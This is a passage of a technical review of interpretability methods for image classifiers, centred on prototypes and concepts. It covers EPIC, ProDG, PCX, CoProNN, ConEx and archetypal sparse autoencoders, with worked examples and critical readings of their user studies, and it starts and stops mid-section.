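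In real networks the remainder can be very large. For ten ImageNet classes in a ResNet-50, Vielhaben and colleagues needed an average of 147 single directions, found by principal component analysis, to cover half of a class vector. They therefore let each concept span many dimensions, about 44 on average, and then needed only about five concepts to cover half. Coverage also depends on the training procedure. For the class "beach wagon", five such concepts covered 89% of the class vector in a ResNet-50 with older training but 49% in one with newer training.

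They also object in principle to adding constraints that make post-hoc concepts easier to interpret, because the model may then appear more interpretable than it is. The objection applies directly to Tan and colleagues' shares of R. A network with built-in explanations can adapt its computation to such a constraint during training, but a trained network's computation is already fixed, so the constraint changes only the explanation.

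Janusz and colleagues' experiments support the view that a frozen network spreads its evidence widely. Their new head on a frozen ConvNeXt-Tiny classified 87.76% of bird photographs correctly with all its prototypes, but only 67.21% with the ten most heavily weighted prototypes per species. Fine-tuning after this reduction raised accuracy to 86.07%. A few prototypes can be enough for accurate classification if further training adapts the model to them, but Tan and colleagues' method does not change the model.

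The split also affects what happens when a user switches off a prototype. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, a network misclassifies a photograph of an oboe. The three prototypes of the wrong class correspond mainly to background, a long thin pipe and a trigger. Setting the pipe prototype's contribution to zero corrects the prediction. This is useful, but it also removes the prototype's share of R, so it doesn't prove that the pipe shape caused the mistake. In the worked example, switching off the head prototype would lower the logit by 3, 4 or 5, depending on the split.

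Tan and colleagues score prototypes by dot product, as concept methods score directions, so "this area looks like a Scott Oriole's head" means only that the area's latent vector has a large component along a certain direction. Showing R as a separate heatmap would make that statement easier to check, but it wouldn't make the directions match distinct parts any better. As Tan and colleagues acknowledge, the method can't find distinct parts that the encoder doesn't separate. Carretero and colleagues see the same limit in every method that works on a frozen encoder, including *EPIC* (Borycki, Trędowicz and Janusz, 2025), which rearranges the latent space instead of splitting the class vectors.

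## Changing the basis of a trained network to obtain prototypes

EPIC, the method by Borycki and colleagues, explains a trained classifier by describing its whole latent space with a new set of coordinates, called a basis, and treating each coordinate as a prototype. A ResNet-34 has 512 coordinates, which all classes share. EPIC does not split the class vectors and, unlike Tan and colleagues' method, leaves no residual to distribute, but a viewer sees only a few of the 512 prototypes for any prediction.

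### Channels as prototypes

Each of the 512 numbers in a grid cell belongs to a channel, and each channel has a 7 by 7 map of values. To illustrate a channel, EPIC adds up its 49 values in each training photograph and selects the five photographs with the highest totals. Yellow boxes mark where the channel is active in those photographs and in the input.

Borycki and colleagues call the selected photographs prototypes. In the terms used so far, the prototype is the direction in the latent space that the channel measures, and the photographs illustrate it. The idea of reading a channel as a prototype comes from PIP-Net and from InfoDisent, which Struski, Rymarczyk and Tabor introduced in 2024. InfoDisent keeps a trained encoder but gives it a modified classification head.

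In an ordinary network, the five photographs may have little in common. Borycki and colleagues give the example of a blue jay classified by a ResNet-18, where the sets of photographs look random. They attribute this to training, which rewards correct predictions and lets a single property spread over many channels.

### A new basis with the same logits

EPIC multiplies every cell vector h by a square matrix U and multiplies the head's weights A by the inverse of U. Averaging can change places with this multiplication, just as it can with a dot product, so the pooled vector z becomes Uz:

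average of Uh₁, …, Uh₄₉ = Uz

new logits = (A U⁻¹)(Uz) = Az

The logits are therefore unchanged, so on ImageNet the ResNet-34 keeps its accuracy of 73.3% and the ResNet-50 keeps its 80.8%.

The proof requires average pooling. Suppose a network instead takes the maximum of each channel, and a photograph has two cells, (1, 0) and (0, 1). The pooled vector is (1, 1). Multiplying the cells by U = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] gives (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their maximum is again (1, 1), but multiplying it by the inverse of U gives (0, 1), not the original pooled vector. EPIC also requires a head with a single linear layer, because otherwise the logit is not a sum with one term per channel.

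The same matrix shows how much a change of basis can alter an explanation. In this example, a photograph has one cell, z = (1, 3), and a class has head weights (2, 1). The last row of the table uses a rotation that aligns the first channel with z.

| Basis | Latent vector | Head weights | Contributions | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 3) | (2, 1) | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| U = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] | (4, 3) | (2, −1) | 8 and −3 | 5 |
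| Rotation | (3.16, 0) | (1.58, −1.58) | 5 and 0 | 5 |

The second channel provides most of the evidence for the class in the original basis, counts against the class in the next basis, and contributes nothing in the last.

To explain a prediction, EPIC replaces negative channel averages with zero, multiplies each average by the head's weight for the predicted class, and shows the channels with the largest products. If it showed only one channel in the middle row, the viewer would see a contribution of 8 to a logit of 5, but not the −3 that offsets part of it.

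### How EPIC chooses the matrix

Borycki and colleagues choose U by a measure they call purity. For a given photograph and channel k, they find the cell where channel k is highest and take its vector p. Purity is the channel's share of that vector's length:

purity = pₖ / ‖p‖

A purity of 1 means that every other channel is zero in that cell. In the worked example, the first channel has a purity of 0.32 in the original basis, 0.80 in the middle row and 1 after the rotation. Contributions can't cancel in a cell with a purity of 1 because only one channel is nonzero.

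Training alternates between two steps:

1. Find the training photographs that activate each channel most.
2. Adjust U to raise the purity of the channels in those photographs, with the encoder and the original head frozen.

Changing U also changes which photographs activate a channel most, so EPIC repeats the search after every two passes (epochs) through the selected photographs. Over 20 epochs, the number of photographs per channel falls from 100 to 5. This process takes up to 16 hours on one graphics card for the larger ImageNet models.

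Borycki and colleagues allow U to be any invertible matrix or restrict it to orthogonal ones, which rotate or reflect the latent space without stretching it. When U is orthogonal, row k is a unit vector uₖ, the channel's value in a cell h is uₖ · h, and the length of the cell vector doesn't change. Purity is therefore the cosine similarity between uₖ and the original cell vector. Training searches for 512 directions at right angles to one another, each aligned as closely as possible with the peak cells of its own photographs.

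EPIC therefore combines concept-based and prototype-based explanation. Like concept methods, it scores an input by projection onto directions, but it fits each direction to typical cases, as prototype methods do.

### What justifies one basis over another

Every invertible matrix preserves the logits, so exact predictions are no reason to prefer the learned basis. Borycki and colleagues instead argue for it using purity and a set of tests on FunnyBirds, a dataset of artificial birds.

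Purity is a weak justification because training maximises it directly. By the end of training, each channel has five photographs, so training adjusts a matrix of 262,144 numbers to raise 2,560 purity values. High purity on those photographs doesn't guarantee that the cells of a new photograph will be pure.

Purity also doesn't depend on the head's weights. The rotation in the example gives the cell a purity of 1 even if that direction has no effect on the class score. EPIC uses the head only afterwards, to select which channels to show. With an orthogonal matrix, two cells can be fully pure in different channels only if their vectors are at right angles. If an encoder gives a bird's crest and its blue wing similar vectors, no rotation can separate them completely.

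FunnyBirds provides better evidence because researchers can delete a beak or a wing from an image and measure the effect on the class score. The tests check whether an explanation includes the parts that matter, whether the importance it assigns to a part matches the effect of deleting that part, and whether the explanation changes when the class changes. EPIC's average over the three equalled the best result for a ResNet-50, in a comparison that included heatmap methods such as Grad-CAM and RISE.

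These tests measure whether an explanation finds the right parts of the bird, but not whether a viewer can tell from five training photographs what a channel responds to, which is the purpose of showing prototypes. The comparison also leaves out the network's original channels, so it's unclear how much of EPIC's result is due to U.

### People's judgements of EPIC's explanations

Borycki and colleagues ran two online studies with 60 participants per dataset and 20 questions per participant. In one, participants saw a photograph with an explanation and judged whether the model's prediction was correct. The table shows how often they were right, separately for correct and wrong predictions.

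| Explanation | ImageNet, model correct | ImageNet, model wrong | Birds, model correct | Birds, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 63.7% | 44.7% | 61.1% | 29.4% |
| InfoDisent | 60.2% | 55.3% | 80.7% | 42.7% |
| ProtoPNet* | – | – | 73.2% | 46.4% |
| Grad-CAM* | 70.8% | 44.8% | 72.4% | 32.8% |

Someone who trusted every prediction would score 100% when the model is correct and 0% when it is wrong, so the two columns have to be read together. On birds, EPIC's participants accepted 61.1% of the correct predictions and 70.6% of the wrong ones, so they trusted the model more when it was wrong. The two bird scores average about 45% for EPIC, below the 50% expected from guessing, and about 62% for InfoDisent.

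Borycki and colleagues note that people also struggle to spot wrong predictions with other kinds of explanation. The results in this table agree, but EPIC has the lowest figure in both bird columns. One possible reason is that a classifier usually confuses a bird with a similar species, whose photographs also match the input well.

In the other study, people saw a photograph with explanations for the model's two highest-scoring classes and had to identify which one the model had predicted. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

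| Explanation | ImageNet | Birds |
|---|---|---|
| EPIC | 56.8% | 55.0% |
| InfoDisent | 59.3% | 64.7% |
| ProtoPNet* | – | 51.5% |
| ProtoConcepts* | – | 62.1% |
| PIP-Net* | – | 60.0% |
| LucidPPN* | – | 67.9% |

EPIC's results are significantly better than guessing, but the improvement is small. At 56.8%, a person gets about 11 questions out of 20 right instead of 10.

The asterisks come from the original tables and probably mark figures from earlier studies. The values for ProtoPNet and ProtoConcepts are the ones Ma and colleagues reported. InfoDisent has no asterisk, but its figures also seem to come from a different analysis than EPIC's. EPIC's standard deviation of 0.495 on ImageNet is what individual right-or-wrong answers would produce, whereas InfoDisent's 0.149 looks like the spread between participants' averages. Different participants and photographs could therefore account for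 some of the gaps.

If the gaps are real, preserving the network exactly may make the explanations less clear. InfoDisent replaces the head, which produces a different classifier. With a ResNet-34, its accuracy on ImageNet is 64.1%, compared with the original's 73.3%. With ConvNeXt-L, a larger and more modern encoder, the loss is only 1.6 percentage points, and on birds InfoDisent's ResNet-34 is 2.3 points more accurate than the original. A museum that can replace its classifier's head might get clearer explanations from InfoDisent, but EPIC is for a museum that has to explain the classifier it already uses.

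### Generating prototypes instead of retrieving them

EPIC needs a collection of photographs to search, which hospitals and banks may be unable to share. Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues (2026), in *ProDG*, replace the search with FLUX.1-schnell, a model that generates images from text. They keep the change of basis, with an orthogonal U, and train it in three steps:

1. Generate images from the names of the classifier's classes. Each channel starts with the class name whose images are purest in that channel.
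2. Hold the prompts fixed and adjust U to raise the purity of the generated images.
3. Hold U fixed and adjust the prompts, in their numerical form, to raise purity further. One penalty keeps each prompt close to its class name, and another discourages near-identical images for the same channel.

After a warm-up in which only U changes, the last two steps alternate for 15,000 iterations. ProDG then generates images for the channels that contribute most to a prediction. It draws a box around the area where each channel is both strong and dominant.

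A generated image is evidence about the classifier because the classifier computes a high value for it, but the image also contains whatever the generator tends to draw. Suppose a channel responds to grass, and the images generated for "tortoise" are the purest in that channel. The viewer would see tortoises on grass, although the tortoises come from the starting prompt, and the box would help only if it excluded the tortoise.

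Retrieved photographs can mislead in a similar way, because tortoises and grass may also occur together in the training data. However, the classifier could have learned from that pairing, whereas a pairing in FLUX's images may reflect only how FLUX was trained.

Borycki and colleagues partly acknowledge this problem. They warn that the method may fail to produce valid prototypes for concepts the generator was not trained on, and that specialised fields would need their own generators. This applies to hospitals, one of their main motivations. Their diversity measure shows that a channel's images differ from one another, but not that the property they share is the one the channel detects. A useful check would be to illustrate the same channel with a second generator and see which properties remain.

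In ProDG's user study, people picked the better of two explanations for ImageNet photographs 73% of the time. The paper lists this beside EPIC's 57% and InfoDisent's 59%, but ProDG's task was easier. One explanation started from the most strongly activated classes and the other from random classes, whereas EPIC's participants had to separate the model's two leading candidates, which are usually more similar. The paper doesn't give the number of participants, and the reported p-value of 0.00003 suggests only about 60 to 80 answers. People did worse on birds, where the classes look more alike.

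Participants also ranked the three methods by how well they reflected the model's decision. ProDG had the best average rank (1.85), followed by InfoDisent (1.95) and EPIC (2.20). The paper reports that ProDG differs significantly from InfoDisent but not from EPIC. These results are inconsistent, because the test applies one threshold to all differences in rank and ProDG is closer to InfoDisent than to EPIC. The ranking therefore deserves little weight.

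### Whether the original channels need changing

EPIC assumes that a trained network's own channels are tangled. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes this for neural networks in general. Part of the argument is based on InceptionV1, another name for GoogLeNet, the network in which Kim and colleagues tested the concept "striped". Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. In a version with ordinary improvements to the architecture, but the same size and training data, 99–100% were.

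This result suggests that messy channels may come from particular architectures, but it doesn't make EPIC unnecessary for a classifier that already has them. Borycki and colleagues' example of random-looking photographs comes from a ResNet-18. EPIC also works on newer designs, whose channels may need less correction.

People can also mistake a clean unit for a tangled one. The best-known tangled neuron in InceptionV1 responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news report, describes Cammarata's new reading, in which the neuron detects a V shape common to both. A viewer who saw only its top photographs would probably have called them unrelated. Borycki and colleagues judged the ResNet-18's channels in much the same way. The news report also cites Chris Potts of Stanford University, who considers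 the essay's broader argument little more than a hunch.

Most of the other recent evidence concerns language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one such model have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the model's output as well as what activates them. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once. One neuron adds the same word, "John", for two unrelated kinds of prompt, questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel and prompts about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program.

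*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons are as sparse a basis as the features of sparse autoencoders, which are additional networks trained to untangle latent vectors. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that most neurons in another language model had a single role or one that clearly dominated, though some had mixed roles.

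These findings don't transfer directly to the last grid of an image classifier, but one reason for preferring the original units also applies there. A language model applies a non-linear function to each of these neurons separately, and a ResNet does the same to each channel with ReLU. The encoder therefore computes each original channel separately, while a channel in EPIC's basis is a weighted mixture of up to 512 original channels. The linear head has no preferred basis, so this argument applies only to the encoder's computation.

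Even when each unit is readable, an explanation may still need many of them. Shone and Dunlap report that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, even though those neurons represent related concepts. Vielhaben and colleagues likewise found that an image classifier's class vectors are spread over many directions. A new basis could help if it concentrated a prediction in fewer channels, but EPIC trains for purity within a cell instead.

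When U is the identity matrix, EPIC's explanations use the original channels. Comparing these with explanations from the learned U could directly test whether a new basis is needed, but neither EPIC's nor ProDG's user studies showed participants both versions.

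## Methods that join concepts and prototypes

PCX (Prototypical Concept-based Explanations) treats a trained network's original channels as its concepts, as EPIC would if its matrix were the identity. Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues (2023) designed it in *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary* to show whether the evidence behind a prediction is typical of the predicted class. PCX uses prototypes as the typical cases and concepts to describe how a new case differs from them.

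Several other methods combine concepts and prototypes for the same reason. A viewer who sees two similar birds needs a named feature to know how they are alike. But a name such as "blur" or "hooked beak" means little for a particular network without examples of what that network responds to.

### Clustering contributions instead of latent vectors

KMEx clusters latent vectors, including features that the classification head may not use. PCX clusters contributions to the prediction, in four steps:

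1. For each training photograph of a class, calculate how much every channel contributed to the class's logit. Dreyer and colleagues use layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the logit back through the network layer by layer. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and received 3 and 1 from two neurons below it, they get 6 and 2.
2. Add up each channel's relevance over all cells of the grid, then divide by the total of the absolute values. The result is a relevance vector with one entry per channel.
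3. Fit a Gaussian mixture model to the relevance vectors of each class. It describes them as a few overlapping clouds, each with a centre μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the entries vary together.
4. Treat each centre as a prototype, and illustrate it with the training photograph whose relevance vector is closest.

A PCX prototype is therefore a typical combination of evidence rather than a typical latent vector. A class can have several prototypes, and the user chooses how many to fit. In one network, the polar bear class had separate prototypes for bears on ice and bears in water.

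In the earlier example, the sparrow class vector (1, −1) gives photographs at (8, 6) and (3, 1) the same logit, although they lie far apart. Their contribution vectors are (8, −6) and (3, −1). Step 2 converts these to (0.57, −0.43) and (0.75, −0.25), so PCX ignores the overall size of the vectors and compares the balance of evidence for and against the class.

### Comparing a case with its nearest prototype

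PCX subtracts the prototype from the new relevance vector. In one of Dreyer and colleagues' examples, a network recognises a flamingo, but water contributes more than usual and the colour red contributes less. This table uses invented numbers to show the calculation.

| Concept | Prototype | New photograph | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feathers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Red colour | 0.40 | 0.15 | −0.25 |
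| Water | 0.20 | 0.45 | +0.25 |

Fraunhofer HHI's *Prototypical Concept-based Explanations* stresses the advantage that a negative difference can reveal a missing feature. A heatmap of the same flamingo could highlight the water but not the lack of red.

To measure how unusual the whole combination is, PCX calculates its log-likelihood under the class's mixture. For a single Gaussian, the likelihood falls as this quantity rises:

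(ν − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (ν − μ)

Here ν is the new relevance vector. The covariance matrix accounts for concepts that usually rise and fall together. Suppose "beak" and "eye" have a correlation of 0.8. If both are one standard deviation above the prototype, the squared Mahalanobis distance is about 1.1. If one is above and the other below by the same amount, it is 10, although the Euclidean distance is the same.

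A photograph with a low log-likelihood for its predicted class counts as an outlier. The user has to set the threshold, for example by checking the log-likelihoods of ordinary photographs not used to fit the mixture.

### How well PCX finds unusual cases

Dreyer and colleagues first tested whether relevance is a better basis for prototypes than activation, the strength of a channel's response. They took groups of eight similar ImageNet classes, such as eight kinds of cat, and fitted one prototype per class. They then assigned new images to the prototypes and tried to detect images from other classes of the same family. The table gives results for VGG-16, ResNet-18 and EfficientNet-B0, in that order.

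| Test | Relevance (LRP) | Mean activation |
|---|---|---|
| Images assigned to the right class | 56.4%, 66.5%, 71.3% | 24.8%, 41.6%, 36.1% |
| Outlier detection | 70.9, 78.8, 82.8 | 55.8, 60.8, 60.2 |
| Effect of removing the top channels | 12.2, 14.2, 7.4 | 11.1, 13.1, 5.9 |

Guessing would assign 12.5% of the images correctly. The outlier score is the probability, as a percentage, that a random outlier looks more unusual than a random ordinary image, so guessing would score 50. Relevance scores much higher in both rows, but part of its lead may come from a shortcut. LRP starts from the logit of one class, so relevance vectors for the same class may be similar partly because they share that starting point. Kenny and Keane's weighted search for training cases had the same problem.

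The last row reports a more direct test of faithfulness, which switches off the channels ranked highest in the nearest prototype and measures the effect on the class logit. Relevance still does better, but only slightly.

The main test was detecting images from unrelated datasets, such as pictures of textures given to a bird classifier. The table shows detection scores averaged over the three networks.

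| Method | Bird classifiers | CIFAR-10 classifiers | ImageNet classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCX, likelihood | 98.0 | 87.2 | 99.1 |
| PCX, plain distance | 97.1 | 80.9 | 98.8 |
| Energy, based on all logits | 87.4 | 89.5 | 99.6 |
| Highest class probability | 92.0 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Gaussians fitted to activations | 80.8 | 64.7 | 84.3 |

PCX is best on birds, while Energy is slightly better on the other two datasets. Energy's average on birds is low mostly because it scored 70.8 with EfficientNet. It scored about 95 and 96 with the other two networks, still below PCX.

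These tests used only one prototype per class, so they don't show that splitting a class into several ways of deciding helps detect unfamiliar images. The covariance matrix is also hard to estimate, because it has 131,328 distinct entries for the 512 channels of a ResNet-18, while each bird species has about 30 training photographs. Dreyer and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates become unstable with few data. This matters little on birds, because plain distance to the centre does almost as well.

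### When a typical prediction is wrong

PCX detects departures from the network's usual behavior, but that behavior may itself be wrong. For the ImageNet class "carton", the most characteristic concept was a grey Chinese watermark that covers many of the training photographs, so a prediction based on the watermark counts as ordinary. PCX also found a group of images showing cartons with cats inside, where cat features raised the "carton" score. When more prototypes were used, this group had its own prototype.

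A blurred picture from an unrelated dataset passed as an ordinary "Windsor tie" because it shared the concept of blur with the prototype. Many training photographs of ties have a low resolution. The relevance scores explained the match, which showing a photograph of a tie beside the blurred picture would not have done.

A person therefore has to inspect the prototypes before relying on the automatic check. This is much less work than inspecting every prediction, but people must be able to interpret the channels. Dreyer and colleagues use single channels for simplicity and note that other sets of concept directions would also work. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies the same procedure to networks that outline or locate objects.

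### Prototypes that define a concept

PCX starts with unnamed channels and summarises their contributions as prototypes. Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment*, reverse the order. Their model is a concept bottleneck model in which people choose the concepts and a set of pictures defines what each one means. It processes a photograph of a face in four steps:

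1. A segmentation network cuts out parts, such as the hair and the nose, and blacks out everything else.
2. An encoder compares each part with every prototype by dot product and turns the results into weights that add up to 1.
3. Each prototype has a list of concepts, such as "blond hair" and "bangs". The part receives a weighted average of these lists, and the model rounds each value to yes or no.
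4. A second network predicts the class from the yes-or-no values, which avoids concept leakage.

The prototypes and their concept lists form a table that people can check. If only two prototypes have the concept "red", then "red" means "looks like the first or the second". The model decodes each prototype into a picture and encodes the picture again, so that the prototype can't carry information that the picture lacks. Halfway through training, real image parts replace these pictures.

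This definition of "red" is only approximate. If a part has a weight of 0.4 for a red prototype and 0.3 for each of two prototypes that are not red, its average for "red" is 0.4, which rounds to "no" even though the part resembles the red prototype most. "Looks like" still means similarity in the latent space, so the hidden compression traces that misled viewers of ProtoPNet could mislead viewers here too.

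Colamonaco and colleagues guarantee that blacked-out pixels don't affect a concept prediction. This guarantee holds only for the encoder, because the segmentation network uses the whole photograph to select which pixels to black out.

The experiments compared the model with an ordinary bottleneck model on celebrity photographs and on pairs of coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to add the digits.

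| Model | Faces: concepts | Faces: task | Digits: concepts | Digits: task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bottleneck | 81.3% | 84.0% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
| Prototype-grounded | 78.5% | 83.0% | 99.2% | 99.7% |
| Network without concepts | – | 84.7% | – | 99.2% |

Using prototypes lowered concept accuracy by 2.8 percentage points on faces, where the model has 120 prototypes, but did not lower it on digits. In tests on a third dataset, adding more prototypes raised accuracy but gave people a longer table to check.

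The table also lets people repair the model. Colamonaco and colleagues relabelled 30% of the images of the digit 3 as 1 and 30% of those of the digit 4 as 8, then trained the model on the faulty data. Removing the prototypes that ended up with the wrong label raised concept accuracy on correctly labelled test images from 92.9% to 96.9%, and correcting their labels raised it from 92.8% to 97.8%. An ordinary bottleneck model has no such table to edit. However, the errors were unusually easy to spot, because a picture of a 3 labelled 1 is obviously wrong.

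A user can also correct a concept in a single prediction. The model then rules out every prototype that disagrees with the correction, which may change other concepts. On digits, this improved accuracy more than correcting the concepts separately. It did worse than separate correction on faces, because one attribute of a face doesn't predict the others well enough.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models with Enhanced Interpretability* (2025), each class prototype is a list of concepts marked 1 for present or 0 for absent. If the prototype has a hooked beak and the model predicts 0.3 for that concept, the mismatch is 0.7, so readers can see how much each named concept adds to the distance from the prototype. In *Interactive Medical Image Analysis with Concept-based Similarity Reasoning* (2025), the model learns one or more prototypes for each named concept in medical images.

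### Generated examples of wild bees

*CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) explains an already trained classifier using generated prototypes, whereas both kinds described so far come from training data. For five species of wild bee, an entomologist chose three concepts: "fuzzy orange", "fuzzy yellow with black stripes" and "smooth shiny dark brown". Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generated pictures of each. The classifier's encoder turns these pictures, some random images and the new photograph into latent vectors. The method then finds the photograph's ten nearest neighbours among the other images and scores each concept by its share of them.

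The classifier still predicts the species, and the neighbours supply only the explanation, for example that a bee belongs to a species because it is fuzzy and orange, not shiny and brown.

Chiaburu and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare the scores with each species' actual features. CoProNN did better than TCAV and IBD, another concept method, on four of the five bee species. On five easily distinguished animals, such as zebras and cheetahs, IBD was best for four.

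Each of the ten neighbours counted towards one concept leaves fewer for the others, which is a weakness when a species has two concepts. *Andrena bicolor*, for example, is both fuzzy orange and shiny brown. An explanation that names only one of the two would have a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the correct answer, and CoProNN's average was 0.78. An explanation also scores well in this comparison if it describes the bee correctly, whether or not the classifier's head relied on those features.

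Chiaburu and colleagues recruited 80 people to identify bees with the classifier's help. Each person saw ten photographs, two of which the classifier had misidentified. The researchers excluded people with fewer than four correct answers. The 34 who saw explanations got 8.24 right on average, and the 41 who saw only the predictions got 8.05. The standard error of this difference is about 0.34, so it could easily be due to chance. People who saw explanations accepted 23.5% of the wrong predictions, compared with 29.3% for those who didn't. Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the explanations help people to spot errors, but this difference could also be due to chance.

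### Showing a concept through its most typical samples

*ConEx* (Elisha, Barkan and colleagues, 2026) automates the choice of concepts. The language model GPT-4o lists visual attributes for each class, such as "yellow legs" for a green heron. A segmentation model searches the photographs for these attributes, and ConEx drops those that the segmenter rarely finds or that cover too little of the object. The concept direction is the mean latent vector of 100 segments that show the attribute minus the mean of 100 segments that show other attributes.

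Using segments instead of whole photographs keeps much of the background out of the concept direction. Directions built from segments had an average cosine similarity of 0.68 with new segments of the same concept, compared with 0.59 for directions built from whole photographs. The method can only find concepts that the language model lists, though, so it would probably miss a watermark like the one on the cartons.

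In a study, 58 participants saw a photograph with one concept highlighted and had to find the matching concept among five from the same class, each represented by its ten most typical samples. The table compares ConEx with ACE, which clusters image segments, and with MCD, Vielhaben and colleagues' method, which lets a concept span many dimensions.

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts people found recognisable |
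|---|---|---|
| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% |
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% |

ConEx's lead in both columns is statistically significant. The absolute figures are harder to interpret because participants could pick up to three candidates. If an answer counted as correct whenever it included the right candidate, someone who always picked three at random would score 60%.

All three methods used typical samples, so the study compares their concepts, not ways of displaying them. It shows that people can often recognise a well-chosen concept from examples alone. It remains untested whether they would do better with its name, or with the name and examples together, and whether recognising the concept helps them predict what the classifier will do.

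### Keeping learned directions close to real data

Sparse autoencoders find concepts without a list of names. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild each latent vector from a few entries of a large dictionary of directions:

latent vector ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₖdₖ, with most of the weights z equal to zero

*Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that several older methods solve the same problem under different constraints. If each latent vector may use only one dictionary entry, the method is k-means and the entries are cluster centres. If the weights and entries must be non-negative, the method is the factorisation that Tan and colleagues use to find bird parts. Researchers call the entries "prototypes", although most of these methods use them as directions.

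Ordinary sparse autoencoders are unstable. Fel and colleagues trained the same autoencoder several times on DINOv2, a large vision model, changing only the random starting values. After they matched the dictionaries as closely as possible, the average cosine similarity between paired directions was only 0.54. They interpreted this as roughly half of the concepts disappearing from one run to the next. The low similarity could also mean that most directions shifted moderately, but either way a concept from one run may have no close counterpart in another.

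To address this, the method requires every direction to be a weighted average of real latent vectors, with no negative weights. If the data consist of (2, 0) and (0, 2), then (1, 1) is allowed but (−1, 3) is not. In practice, the method uses weighted averages of 32,000 k-means centres instead of the full data, and a relaxed version allows small departures from these averages.

| Measure | Ordinary (TopK) | Relaxed archetypal | Convex factorisation |
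|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in the latent vectors explained | 89.5% | 89.3% | 55.5% |
| Similarity between repeated runs | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Distance of directions from real data | 0.55 | 0.06 | 0.09 |

The relaxed version is as stable as the older factorisation and rebuilds the latent vectors almost as well as an ordinary sparse autoencoder. Some of the stability may come from how the dictionaries are initialised. In the published pseudocode, each dictionary starts as a fixed list of cluster centres, so runs that use the same centres have the same starting point.

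Stable directions can still be wrong, so Fel and colleagues also tested them on collages of known objects. With a ResNet-50, a single dictionary entry detected whether an object was present with 96% accuracy on average, compared with 82% for the ordinary version. The archetypal directions also matched the class vectors of trained heads more closely, but this advantage is less convincing because a direction for a rabbit's ear should not match the whole class vector for "rabbit".

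Applied to DINOv2, the method found separate concepts for rabbits' ears, faces and paws, and another that responds to barbers but not their customers. People still had to name these concepts.

In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) question whether concepts are directions. They propose that each latent vector in DINOv2 is a mixture of a few typical landmarks, such as a rabbit among animals, brown among colours and fluffy among textures. If they are right, a concept would be a region spanned by such landmarks, and a set of typical cases would describe it better than any single direction.

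## Examples against prototypes for heartbeat and sensor signals

Few people can read an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. The choice between showing a real recording and a simplified prototype therefore matters more for such data than for photographs, in which most people can recognise details such as a rabbit's ear. Researchers have asked people which explanations they prefer and, separately, tested whether people can use them to classify new signals.

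### What people preferred for four kinds of data

In *How Can I Explain This to You?*, Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers for small photographs, tweets, spoken words and heartbeats. They asked 455 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to compare explanations of the classifiers' predictions. Each question showed an input, the prediction and explanations by two randomly selected methods, and participants picked the explanation they thought was better. The study collected 4,970 of these choices.

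Five of the six methods mark the parts of the input that mattered. The sixth, ExMatchina, retrieves the training cases whose latent vectors are most similar to the input's. The table shows how often people chose each method when it was an option.

| Method | Images | Text | Audio | ECGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExMatchina (examples) | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| LIME | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
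| Grad-CAM++ | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| Saliency maps | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
| SHAP | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |
| Anchor | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |

People clearly preferred examples for images, audio and ECGs. For text, the nearest tweets sometimes seemed unrelated to the input, and people preferred LIME, which labels individual words as positive or negative.

People chose between two methods at a time, so each column averages 50% and a method's share depends on which methods it was compared with. For ECGs, examples were compared only with three kinds of highlighting, two of them designed for images. We therefore can't tell from this result whether people would prefer examples to prototypes.

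Some of the highlights may have lost to examples because they accurately showed what the classifier relied on. Jeyakumar and colleagues report that highlighting methods sometimes marked the sky to explain "airplane", or the flat stretches of an ECG instead of its spikes. If the classifier did rely on the sky, a photograph of a similar airplane would look like a better explanation but reveal less. In the reviews NeurIPS published with the study, *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), one reviewer raised this problem and suggested having people guess what the model predicts, with a control group that sees no explanation. Another reviewer doubted that laypeople could judge explanations of ECGs at all.

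In a study of motion sensors, however, people preferred concept-based explanations to examples. *X-CHAR* (Jeyakumar, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) presents a concept bottleneck model that names simple activities in the order they occur. In one case, the model classified a nurse's work as unsanitary because the nurse measured blood glucose before cleaning the patient. Seventy-five people compared these sequences with examples and heatmaps on three datasets. They chose the sequences 72–88% of the time when these were available, and examples came second.

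The sequences came from a different network than the examples did, so the study compares networks as well as explanation styles. The result is still plausible, because someone who can't read one graph of acceleration may learn little from three similar ones, whereas reading "measured blood glucose" takes no such skill.

### Three sources of explanations

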